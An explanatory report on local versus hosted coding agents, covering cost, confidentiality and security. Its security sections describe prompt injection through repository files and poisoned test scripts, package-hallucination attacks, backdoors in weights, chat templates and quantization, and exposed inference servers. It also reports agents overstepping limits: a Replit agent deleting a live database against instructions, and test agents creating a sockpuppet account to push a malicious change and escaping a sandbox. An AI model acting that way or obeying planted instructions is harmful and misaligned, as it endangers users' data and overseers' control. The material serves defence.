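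Close supervision also makes an agent's autonomy less valuable. A programmer who wants to understand every change will break the work into short steps anyway, and those are the kind of task local models do best. This part of the argument is plausible, but it rests more on experience than on measurement.

### Why it can decide longer work

The same imec result also supports the case against local models. If an agent fails on two tasks out of three, the user has to spend time finding out which ones succeeded, even when the model is free. With a failure rate like Qwen3.8-27B's on Terminal-Bench 4.1, there is little point in starting a long job and coming back later.

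Benchmarks may even understate the difference, because they stop once the tests pass. Peng and colleagues studied what happened afterwards in a production codebase at the Taiwanese manufacturer Pegatron. One developer worked for 28 days with Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in Claude Code, then for the next 28 days with GLM-5.1 and later GLM-5.2, in a four-bit version running on four B200-class accelerators, with OpenCode as the harness.

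The developer changed a similar amount of code in both periods, but defect repairs made up 45.9% of commits with Opus and 74.9% with GLM. At every level of task difficulty, the odds that a commit was a repair were between 2.6 and 4.9 times as high with GLM. Commit times also suggested that more of the work with GLM got stuck in long stretches of debugging and that the overall pace was slower.

GLM-5.2 was five points behind Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index at the time and tied with it in imec's sample. If the Pegatron figures reflect a difference between the models, a small gap on benchmarks can become a large one in maintenance, even for a model that needs four accelerators. A single-accelerator model would presumably do worse.

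The study cannot show that the model was the cause, because it followed one person without random assignment, and the model, harness, precision and date all changed together. New features tend to need repairs some weeks later, so a second month could contain more repairs whichever model wrote the code. The share of repair commits also depends on how often an agent commits its work. The consistency across difficulty levels makes a real effect more likely, but its size is very uncertain.

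The two cases mostly concern different kinds of work. The evidence suggests that a local model is often good enough when a job can be divided into steps that a person or a good test can check easily. For long unattended jobs, or changes whose faults appear only weeks later, the evidence favours a hosted model, and the terminal results are the strongest part of that evidence.

### Using both

A team can also split work between local and hosted models. It can sort tasks in advance, sending routine ones to the local model and hard ones to the hosted model. It can also have the local model try every task first and send the ones it fails to the hosted model. A third option is to have the hosted model plan the work and the local model carry out the steps. Providers already sell cheap models for carrying out a larger model's plans. PYMNTS describes Meta's Muse Ember, which costs $0.10 per million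 input tokens, as a model that handles routine work while a bigger one plans.

imec's numbers give an idea of what trying the local model first could save. Qwen3.6 would attempt all 64 tasks for about $1.43 and leave 40 unsolved. Sending those to Opus at its average price would add about $62, for a total of $63 compared with $98 for Opus alone. The combination should solve at least as many tasks as Opus does by itself.

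That is close to the best possible result, since the unsolved tasks are likely to be harder and use more tokens than average. The calculation also assumes that every failure is recognized, which imec could do with its hidden tests. In ordinary work, some faulty repairs would look finished and never reach the hosted model. Tasks that did reach it would be delayed by the failed local attempt.

Peng and colleagues tested assigning requests to models in advance by replaying their logs as if a gateway had divided the requests between Opus and GLM. No rule for dividing the requests beat using Opus for everything on both cost and quality. Sending more work to the local model saved money on infrastructure but raised the defect rate. The replay only recalculated results from existing logs, so it could not show how actually using both models would have changed later work.

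The total saving depended on how the company accounted for its hardware. Repeated input made up 99.3% of Opus's input tokens, and the discount on it lowered the effective price to $0.57 per million tokens, compared with $2.83 for the local cluster. Once Peng and colleagues included labour and other costs, the local set-up was still 40.1% cheaper if other users shared the accelerators, but 43.8% more expensive if the company reserved them for this work. A company running a mixed system often has to pay for both idle hardware and the hosted service.

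Planning with a hosted model adds overhead, which exceeded the savings in the delegation tests but not in the home-automation study. This approach seems most promising when instructions are short, one plan covers many similar steps, and a program can check the results.

### What a mixture does to confidentiality

Someone who chose a local model to keep code private loses part of that protection by combining it with a hosted one. A hosted planner must receive enough of the project to plan, and if it also reviews the local model's work, it receives the new code too. When the local model can't solve a task and passes it to the hosted model, the simplest harness design sends the whole conversation. That may include every file the local agent opened, the output of its commands, and any passwords in either.

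A team that sends only its hardest 20% of tasks to a hosted model may still reveal most of an important component, because hard tasks tend to involve many files. The share of requests sent out is therefore a poor measure of the share of code disclosed. If the team rents an accelerator to run an open-weight model instead, the model provider receives nothing, but the code still goes to a machine that another company controls.

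Some work can be split between hosted and local models more safely. In the survey study, the question wording and the list of answer codes could be public while the individual answers were private. A hosted model could write a script from the public description, and a local agent could run it on the data and correct the errors. This protects the answers only if error messages that contain them also stay local. For software, a developer might give the hosted model a written description of an interface and some invented test data, and keep the existing code local. The hosted model will then have less information about the project and may write code that doesn't fit it.

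When choosing between a local and a hosted model, a harness should check whether the code is allowed to leave the machine before it checks how difficult the task is. It could allow hosted models for a public library and refuse them for a customer's repository, even after the local model has failed three times. The refusal also has to cover fallbacks, because a harness that switches to a hosted model whenever the local server is slow or out of memory can send private code to a provider.

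## How a local agent can do harm

A coding agent can do whatever its execution environment allows. In the simplest local set-up, that is nearly everything the developer can do on the machine.

### What is at stake, and how harm gets in

Credentials are usually the most valuable things a local agent can reach. A developer's machine tends to hold a GitHub token, cloud service keys and SSH keys, and a thief who copies them can use them from anywhere. The agent can also reach the source code, the developer's other files and the local network, where file servers and test databases may accept any connection from inside. If the developer maintains a public package, an agent that can publish a new version can harm everyone who installs it.

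*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) lists what general-purpose agents need to work: a key for the model service, account credentials, local files and third-party add-ons. A local coding agent can work without the key, but it still needs the others.

In *SideKernel*, a paper about a sandbox for Macs, Prasakis (2026) distinguishes harm to the agent's own machine, such as deleting files or installing malware, from harm through the network, such as sending data out or attacking other computers. Prasakis treats the agent as hostile because a confused model can run the same command as a hijacked one. In an informal survey of 68 people who use coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. Many respondents came from Prasakis's professional and university networks, so the figure is only a rough estimate.

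Apart from tampered model files and exposed inference servers, harm can arise in three ways. The agent may read text that an attacker wrote, install a malicious package, or make a mistake with no attacker involved. Add-ons called skills can combine the first two, because they consist of written instructions and may include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

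### From a repository file to a stolen key

Suppose the developer with the date-import bug downloads a small open-source library for parsing dates and asks the agent to get it working. Someone has added a paragraph for AI agents to the library's setup notes that describes sending the machine's access keys to an outside address as a normal installation step. This is a prompt injection, and it succeeds only if four conditions hold.

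First, the agent has to read the text. The developer may never see it, because GitHub doesn't display HTML comments, but an agent that fetches the raw file receives them. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed code changes and comments for such hidden text. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items, and four more in the project descriptions of the two million most popular repositories.

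An agent that read 10,000 random items a year would have about a 0.3% chance of encountering one of these attacks. The true risk is higher, because the search did not cover visible text, source code or instruction files for agents. But 24 of the 43 attacks targeted the agents that maintainers use to sort issues and check code, not a developer's own agent. Attacks also stay online for a long time, and 34 of the 43 were still up, unchanged, in November 2026.

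Second, the model has to follow the text. This can happen because it has no reliable way to tell the developer's instructions from text in the files it reads. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five hosted models with simulated tools. Four models never complied, while the smallest, GPT-5.6 Luna, carried out all or part of eight attacks. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test could not show what would happen over a longer session.

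Third, the harness has to permit the command, through its rules or the developer's approval. Permission to run tests may be enough, since a test can run other code.

Fourth, there has to be a way to send the data off the machine, such as a web request or a push to a public repository. Without one, the keys stay on the machine, although the command may still have damaged files there.

Malicious code can bypass the second condition. If an attacker hides a script in a test file, the model can run it without following any planted instruction, because the user asked it to run the tests. *Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this works by putting malicious scripts into 20 real projects and giving Codex, running the hosted model GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs in them. An attack counted as successful if a planted secret reached a dummy server. Each row below covers about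 480 runs.

| Job | Runs in which the secret left |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

An agent asked to run the tests runs all of them, including the poisoned one, whereas an agent fixing a bug chooses which files to open and run. Running the tests was also the riskiest job with GPT-5.5 in OpenCode and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

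Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but did not clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in two other agent frameworks, which often carried out a harmful action before refusing it.

### How often models follow injected instructions

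The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, calls these attacks agent hijacking. In early tests, CAISI extended AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions, to cover harms such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. The agent frequently followed the planted instructions.

In September 2025, NIST compared open-weight and hosted models in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading US models.

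By mid-2026 the best open-weight models had become harder to hijack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When a program kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed US models. Both GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek model are too large for a single accelerator.

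Four other studies from 2026 included smaller models:

- Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, ran Qwen3.6-27B on 1,838 cases from DTap, which simulates services such as email and payments.
- *INFUSE* (2026) compared somewhat older models on agent tasks.
- *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested an instruction to replace a well-known Python library with a lookalike. The instruction was in a rule file, the notes for agents that a harness loads automatically.
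- *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) used document-processing tasks.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The rule-file figures are simple averages over five libraries, with every model running in OpenHands.

| Test | Open-weight models | Hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| DTap cases, Chen, Peng and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B 50.8% | GPT-5.5 20.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 8.1% |
| *INFUSE* | Gemma 3 27B 13.8%, Qwen3-4B 10.4% | GPT-5 26.3%, GPT-5.4 12.6% |
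| Rule files, *Package Hallucination Attacks* | GLM-4.7-Flash 88%, Gemma 4 31B 87%, Devstral Small 2 58% | GPT-5.5 76%, GPT-5.3-Codex 73% |
| Documents, *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B 89.7%, Llama 3.1 8B 85.5% | GPT-4o 55.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 10.7% |

The attacks differ, so only figures within a row are comparable. Hosted models did much better in the first and last rows, but the middle two show no consistent gap. The first row is the most relevant to a current local set-up because Qwen3.6-27B is only one generation old. However, Qwen ran with reasoning disabled, and each of the three models in that row used a different harness.

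The harness alone can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. *CARI* (2026) reports that, with the attack text unchanged, the success rate against GPT-5.4-mini fell from 84.7% in the minimal mini-SWE-agent to 61.3% in Codex. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% in mini-SWE-agent to 58.7% in Claude Code. Differences that large could explain much of the gap in the first row.

An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which only 2.51% of chats in the coding scenarios ended in a successful attack on a leading model, but that figure counts every failed attempt. In Chen, Peng and colleagues' tests, a standard injection worked on Qwen3.6-27B in 26.9% of AgentDojo cases. When the attacker could try up to 800 versions per case, the rate was 81.3% on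 a smaller sample. Open weights make this easy because an attacker can download the same model and test attacks in private, whereas a hosted provider might notice hundreds of attempts.

#### Size, training or filters

Model size doesn't explain the differences well. The very small models in the last row did badly, but they are also old. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 followed injections three times as often as the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. In the rule-file tests, more capable models tended to comply more, probably because they are better at following rule files in general. For example, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made the swap in only about 35% of cases.

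The evidence for training is much stronger, because Chen, Peng and colleagues changed the training and kept the model the same. Each training example paired an ordinary request with data containing a planted instruction. The training favoured the answer the original model gave when the planted instruction was absent, and penalized the answer that followed the instruction. Another model rewrote each planted instruction up to 240 times to find the most effective version, so that the examples would be hard.

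| Test of Qwen3.6-27B | Original | Earlier security training | New training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| AgentDojo, standard attack | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |

The model's success on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. The earlier method, which trained on simple injections, gave little protection against harder ones. The researchers have released the new weights, but a local user can't simply swap them in, because the harness also has to mark untrusted text. In a code repository, it is hard to decide which text to mark. A rule file, for example, arrives with the project like any other file, yet the agent is supposed to follow it.

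The effect of provider-side filters is still unclear. CAISI tested hosted models with their providers' safeguards switched on and ran the open-weight models on its own servers. This matches what users get, but the hosted models' results don't separate the model's own resistance from the filter's. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 attacks, and in six cases it still returned none after they removed the hidden text. A filter or the model itself could have caused the missing answers.

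FAR.AI points out in *Security Stress Test* that providers can fix a hosted model after someone finds a weakness, but they can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. A local user stays exposed until they switch to a better version.

### Packages that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend installing a package that no one has published. An attacker can look for made-up names that models often produce, then publish malicious code under one of them. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript, and neither reviews a first upload.

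Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models and checked the package names in their answers against both registries. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions were invented, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented name. An earlier study of models from 2023 and 2024 found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The only open-weight model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, invented 4.8%, about the same as the hosted models.

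However, DeepSeek V3.2 is far too large for one accelerator. Churilov did not test small or quantized models and warns that they may still invent package names at the older, higher rates. The test also did not let models search for a package before naming it, as agents often can.

An invented package name usually does no harm, because the installation fails and the agent reads the error. The rule-file study included 87 Claude Code tasks designed to make the agent replace NumPy, a widely used Python library, with a lookalike. In 33 of them, the agent imported the lookalike, found that it was not installed and went back to NumPy. An invented name is dangerous when a package with that name exists, because the installation succeeds and the agent sees no error.

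Of the 2,282 invented package names in Churilov's data, only 25 appeared on a registry within about six months, and at least one of those carried malware. If about 3% of answers contain an invented name and 1% of such names later become real packages, roughly three answers in 10,000 would name a package that someone had registered, though not necessarily with bad intent.

That estimate assumes people register names at random. An attacker would choose popular ones, such as the 104 names that all five models invented. The models also still suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had already removed as malware.

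An attacker can also combine a package with an injection by planting text that names the package to install. In *CARI*, Codex and Claude Code blocked every attempt to add a false login key, but installed an untrusted package in at least 93% of attempts. Installing packages is so common in programming that the request hardly stands out.

### Damage without an attacker

An agent can destroy data while trying to help. Many test suites empty their database before they start. If a project's settings point to the live database, an agent will erase real records just by running the tests. A clean-up command with the wrong path can delete another project. An agent that resets a repository to undo its own edits can also discard the developer's uncommitted work.

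In the best-known case, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported in July 2025 that Replit's hosted coding agent had deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything.

There seem to be no published figures for how often local coding agents run destructive commands. The nearest evidence comes from the home-automation study, where models asked to control a device that did not exist sometimes tried to operate a real one instead. A coding agent that made a similar mistake might delete the wrong folder.

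More capable agents have caused more elaborate trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skill of seven models in 122 runs. It found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, across 10 of the runs, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In the most serious case, according to the institute's report (quoted by Willison), an agent using Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and tried to get a malicious change into an open-source project. It then opened a second account, posing as another person, to endorse the change. The maintainer rejected the change.

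Agents in those tests also planted hidden instructions for AI coding systems, so an agent that oversteps its task can expose other agents to prompt injection. Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and then hacked Hugging Face. All these agents used hosted models on security tests, which reward breaking into systems, so the figures don't show how often such behavior occurs in ordinary programming. A 30-billion-parameter model is also much less likely to carry out such an attack. For its user, a wrong path or a misread setting is probably the greater risk.

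### Does local mean private?

Running the model locally keeps the prompt, and the source code in it, away from any model provider. But the agent's commands run on the user's machine whether the model is local or hosted, and they can still send data out. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, a script that the agent had started sent out the secret. The script would have worked just as well if GPT-5.4 had been running locally. If a local model also follows injected instructions more often than a hosted one, as the DTap figures suggest, a developer who switches to one for privacy may increase the risk of theft.

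Running a model locally keeps the user's code from the model provider, but the code stays private only if the agent has no network access or can reach only places that the user trusts.

The obvious defense is to disconnect the agent completely. This is possible with a local model, whereas an agent that uses a hosted model needs at least a connection to the provider. If the sandbox has no route to the internet or to other machines on the local network, a hijacked agent can't send the keys anywhere or install a malicious package from a public registry.

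Working offline also has drawbacks. The agent can't install missing dependencies, look up documentation, read GitHub issues or push its work. It has to rely more on what the model learned in training, which is a serious handicap with new or little-known libraries, where local models are already weak. Setting up an unfamiliar project may be impossible unless someone has downloaded everything it needs beforehand.

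No study seems to have measured how many fewer tasks an agent completes when it is offline. The difference may be small for repairs to a project that already builds, because the dependencies are installed and the fix is usually in the project's own files. A team could measure it by running its private test tasks with and without a connection.

An offline agent can still delete files or leave something harmful in the code. For example, a planted instruction might lead it to add a line to a build script. The line would do nothing while the sandbox is disconnected, but it could send the keys out when the developer later runs the script on a connected machine. Someone therefore has to review the agent's changes before they run anywhere with network access.

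## Security of model files and the inference server

An attacker can also target a local agent through the model or the server that runs it, before the agent reads any files. Someone who downloads a model trusts that the file contains only data, that the program reading it handles bad data safely, and that nobody has tampered with the chat template or the weights. The user often has to trust a stranger too, because developers usually publish full-precision weights and volunteers make many of the quantized files that people run, as Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*.

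### Files that can run code

PyTorch, the most common library for training models, traditionally saves them with pickle, Python's general format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects, and Python runs them as it loads the file. The instructions can import and call functions, so loading a malicious file can run a shell command.

Safetensors and GGUF files hold only data in a fixed layout, with no instructions for the loader to carry out. llama.cpp and Ollama use GGUF, and most current models come as safetensors, so the user of a local coding agent rarely needs a pickle file. In *DITTO*, however, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) still found pickle files in 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers who convert a model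 to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so users may want to check which one a program loads.

Hugging Face scans pickle files with PickleScan. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless files, apparently including all 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. The researchers' own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in a benchmark they built and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. Avoiding pickle is simpler than relying on either scanner.

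### Why the parser still matters

llama.cpp reads GGUF files with C++ code, which does not automatically keep the program within the memory it has reserved. Many of the resulting bugs are integer overflows. A computer stores a size in a fixed number of bits, and a result that is too large wraps around to a small one. With 8 bits the largest number is 255, so 16 × 17 gives 16 instead of 272. A parser that multiplies a tensor's dimensions this way could reserve 16 bytes and then copy 272 into them. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may crash the program or let the file's creator run code.

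Real parsers use larger numbers, but an attacker can write very large dimensions into a file. The table's sources are OSV's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025), NVD's *CVE-2025-53630*, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026).

| llama.cpp flaw | Published | Cause | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-52566 | June 2025 | Tokenizer confuses signed and unsigned sizes | Writes outside reserved memory | b5721 |
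| CVE-2025-53630 | July 2025 | Integer overflow while reading GGUF | Reads and writes outside reserved memory | commit 26a48ad |
| CVE-2026-27940 | March 2026 | Overflows that the 2025 fix missed | Writes at least 528 bytes too many | b8146 |
| CVE-2026-33298 | March 2026 | Overflow in the calculation of tensor size | Possible code execution | b7824 |

llama.cpp numbers its builds in order, so b8146 and later builds contain all four fixes. Programs that bundle their own copy of llama.cpp need separate updates.

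### Tampered chat templates

The chat template in a GGUF file is usually a small program written in Jinja2, and the server runs it on every request. Fogel and colleagues added fewer than ten lines to such templates without changing the weights. The extra lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase and, if they find it, insert a hidden instruction at the top of the prompt.

The tests covered 18 models on four inference servers. With the trigger present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%, and the models included an attacker's web address in more than 80% of attempts. Without the trigger, there was no measured change. The altered files passed all of Hugging Face's automated scans. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes much the same attack.

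An older bug in llama-cpp-python, a Python interface to llama.cpp, let a template run code on the machine. Sandboxing the template fixed that, but it does not stop hidden instructions, because templates normally add text to the prompt. To look for hidden instructions, a user can compare the template with the one the model's developer published. Volunteers also change templates to fix real bugs, so someone has to read any differences.

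### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model to appear only in response to a trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example, a model that names capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess the phrase to discover the backdoor.

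In a coding agent, the triggered behaviour can be a command. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B on about 2,400 solved coding tasks. They added altered examples in which a tool result contained a trigger word and the model's next reply included a harmful command. They paired each altered example with its unaltered version so that the model would learn to respond only to the trigger. They then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks to restore coding ability lost in the fine-tuning.

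The commands deleted the working folder, leaked the user's later shell commands or opened the machine to remote control. To test the attack, Syros and colleagues put the trigger into file names and file contents in five open-source projects that the models had not seen in training. The attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials with one altered example for every two ordinary ones, and in 33% to 63% with one for every four. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger.

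The training examples came from Claude Code, but the backdoor also worked in other harnesses. One version succeeded in 74% to 77% of trials in Pi and 37% to 63% in Codex. The researchers also restricted the backdoor to Claude Code by making it depend on a tool that only Claude Code offers, and the trigger word then had no effect in Pi. A model's behaviour in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

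The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and then recovered to 40.9%, while the attack's success rate reached 96.2%. The larger model stayed seven points below its original score, mostly because more of its runs timed out. A user would notice this gap only by also testing the original model.

Models with this backdoor mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, and when the researchers removed that step from training, the backdoor's success rate on new projects fell to 1% or less. Someone reading the agent's log could have spotted the backdoor, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which poisoned models produced innocent-looking reasoning.

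As with prompt injection, the attacker has to get text into the agent's context. But the trigger can be a meaningless word in a file name, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would not detect it.

### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

Quantization can act as the trigger, because it rounds many different weights to the same value. In the earlier example with steps of 0.02, every weight between 0.05 and 0.07 becomes 0.06. An attacker trains a malicious model and works out this range for each weight, then trains the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. The published 16-bit model behaves well, but rounding it restores the malicious model, even if the person who quantizes it is honest.

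GGUF's popular "k-quant" types are harder to attack because they choose the steps for a whole block of weights together. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, got around this by estimating the safe ranges from the rounding errors and leaving the most influential weights alone. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B with Q4_K_M, a common four-bit type, were:

| Measure | Original model | Tampered, full precision | Tampered, four-bit |
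|---|---|---|---|
| Code with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |

At full precision, the model that had been tampered with to write insecure code looked safer than the original, which could attract users. Its score on a standard coding test hardly changed after quantization. A single model designed to attack nine GGUF types at once was less effective, but with every type, at most 44% of its code was free of detected vulnerabilities.

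*AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) applied the idea to tool calls, using six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The attacks required both quantization and a trigger phrase. They never worked at full precision, but succeeded 76% to 100% of the time under whichever of three quantization formats was most favourable to the attacker. These formats came from the bitsandbytes library, not GGUF. In a small extra test, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with AWQ but never with GPTQ. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) also found that success depended on the method and the model, not just the number of bits.

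The file to test is the exact quantized one that will run. Testing it would probably expose behaviour like the insecure code above, which needs no trigger phrase, but would miss Liu and Yan's backdoor unless the tester happened to use its trigger phrase.

Egashira and colleagues restored code security by adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing, but the right amount differed between models, and too much made them less capable. *ReQOR* (2026) proposes repairing the quantized model by comparing its internal computations with those of the full-precision version on harmless text. This requires both versions of the model but no knowledge of the attack.

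A dishonest person who quantizes a model has easier ways to compromise it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes earlier attacks that plant a backdoor during quantization or change how a compromised tool rounds the weights. Users can avoid these attacks by quantizing the developer's own release with a trusted program, but this doesn't protect them if that release was already poisoned.

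### What checksums and signatures establish

A checksum is a short value computed from a file's contents. If it matches the value the publisher lists, the download is almost certainly identical to the publisher's file. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. Neither shows how the publisher trained the model or whether the publisher was honest.

Liu and Yan demonstrated the limit of checksums with a single 9-billion-parameter model. They loaded byte-for-byte identical weights in two servers, one running at 16 bits and the other at 4, so any checksum would have matched for both. The 16-bit server behaved normally, and the 4-bit server carried out the attack on every test request.

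The developer's checksum can't validate a volunteer's quantized copy, because quantization creates a different file. A user who has the original weights can compare the two for unexpected changes, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the edits it tested could remain visible in such a comparison. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes weights, so a difference alone is weak evidence of tampering.

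Researchers created all the weight and template backdoors described here, and Liu and Yan do not claim that any public model contains one. Malicious pickle files, however, have appeared on Hugging Face. For most users, downloading safetensors or GGUF files from the developer's own account, or from a quantizer with an established record, is a proportionate precaution.

### The inference server as a network service

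An inference server accepts requests over a network connection even when the harness runs on the same computer. An ordinary installation of Ollama listens only at 127.0.0.1, so other machines can't connect. However, *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the official Docker image listens on every network interface, and that tutorials often tell users to change the setting so they can connect from another device. Someone who runs the server on a DGX Spark and works from a laptop is likely to make that change.

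Ollama has no built-in authentication. Anyone who can connect to it can run models on the owner's hardware, download new ones or delete existing ones. llama.cpp's server and vLLM can require an API key, but neither does by default, and vLLM listens on all network interfaces unless the user specifies an address.

Other accounts on the same computer can still reach an inference server that listens only on 127.0.0.1. A web page open in the user's browser may also try to send requests to that address. Browsers restrict what such pages can do, and Ollama by default accepts browser requests only from local origins. A user who configures Ollama to accept every origin, in order to get a web interface working, removes Ollama's restriction.

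*Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) recommends keeping servers at the local address and putting any remote access behind a VPN or a proxy that requires a login. A login page on a web interface does not protect the server behind it if that server still accepts direct connections.

When several people share a server, prefix caching can leak information between them. If the start of a request matches text in the cache, the first token arrives sooner, so one user can time requests to test guesses about what another has sent. vLLM's developers disclosed this as CVE-2025-46570 in May 2025. In version 0.9.0, a request can include a secret value that separates one user's cache from another's, but the harness or proxy has to supply it.

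### How many servers are exposed

Counts of exposed Ollama servers range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000, partly because they measure different things.

- SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* recorded 175,108 different hosts over 293 days, many of them only once.
- Xu and colleagues scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 and found 152,137 different addresses. On the last day, 16,059 responded, up from 10,473 on the first.
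- insecurestack, in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, found over 25,000 servers through the search engine Shodan in April 2026. The same search had found 1,139 in September 2025, but Shodan had probably also become better at recognizing Ollama.
- The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) put the number of servers affected by one flaw at over 300,000.

The daily scan is the best evidence of how many servers are open at a given moment. Cumulative totals include servers that have since closed and can count a machine twice if its address changes. Half of the addresses in the daily scan appeared on five days or fewer, and about a tenth appeared on at least 90 days.

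SentinelLABS also reports that 48% of hosts advertised tool calling, which it treats as an ability to execute code. This probably overstates the danger, because the label in Ollama means that a model can write tool calls, and a harness still has to carry them out.

### Flaws in Ollama and vLLM

The most serious recent Ollama flaw, nicknamed Bleeding Llama, combined a parser bug with missing authentication. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), a GGUF file could have a declared size larger than its actual data. While quantizing the file, the server read past the end of its reserved memory and copied the contents into the new model. These could include access keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* explains that an attacker could then have the server upload that model elsewhere, again without logging in.

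Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw. Borecraft reports that the fix had been available since 25 February, more than two months before the public advisory of 4 May, which left many users with no particular reason to install it. CERT/CC describes a similar flaw in Ollama's quantization code, CVE-2026-5757, but Borecraft could not establish whether the same update fixes it.

Few exposed servers get such updates. For five earlier flaws, Xu and colleagues saw in-place upgrades at only 0.43% to 2.90% of vulnerable addresses. A server kept off the internet still needs updates, because a hijacked agent on the same machine can usually reach it at 127.0.0.1.

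CVE-2025-62164 was a flaw in how vLLM handled prompt embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a client can send instead of text. The server did not check these lists properly, so a client could send a malformed one to crash the server or possibly run code on it. Version 0.11.1 fixed the flaw in November 2025.

### Giving a container access to the card

Many people run the inference server in a container, which separates its files and processes from the rest of the machine but shares the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. On NVIDIA hardware, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives the container access to the GPU. The toolkit runs on the host with high privileges, so a flaw in it can let malicious code in the container take control of the whole machine.

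| Container Toolkit flaw | Cause | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | Race condition with a crafted image | Access to the host's files | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | Race condition with a crafted image | Access to the host's files | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | Unsafe start-up step | Code runs with elevated permissions | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Race condition | Code execution and higher privileges | 1.19.1 |

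In these race conditions, the program checks that something is safe, but an attacker can change it before the program uses it. AVID and Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describe the first two flaws, which both affected the default configuration. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) covers the start-up flaw, which BeyondMachines says could give an attacker complete control of the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the newest flaw to 1 July 2026 and rates it 8.5 out of 10 for severity, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* identifies the version that fixes it.

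The two flaws that require a crafted image mainly endanger people who run containers from unknown publishers. An agent that can build and start its own containers could also supply such an image, so giving it that ability along with access to the accelerator is riskier than running it in a container someone else prepared.

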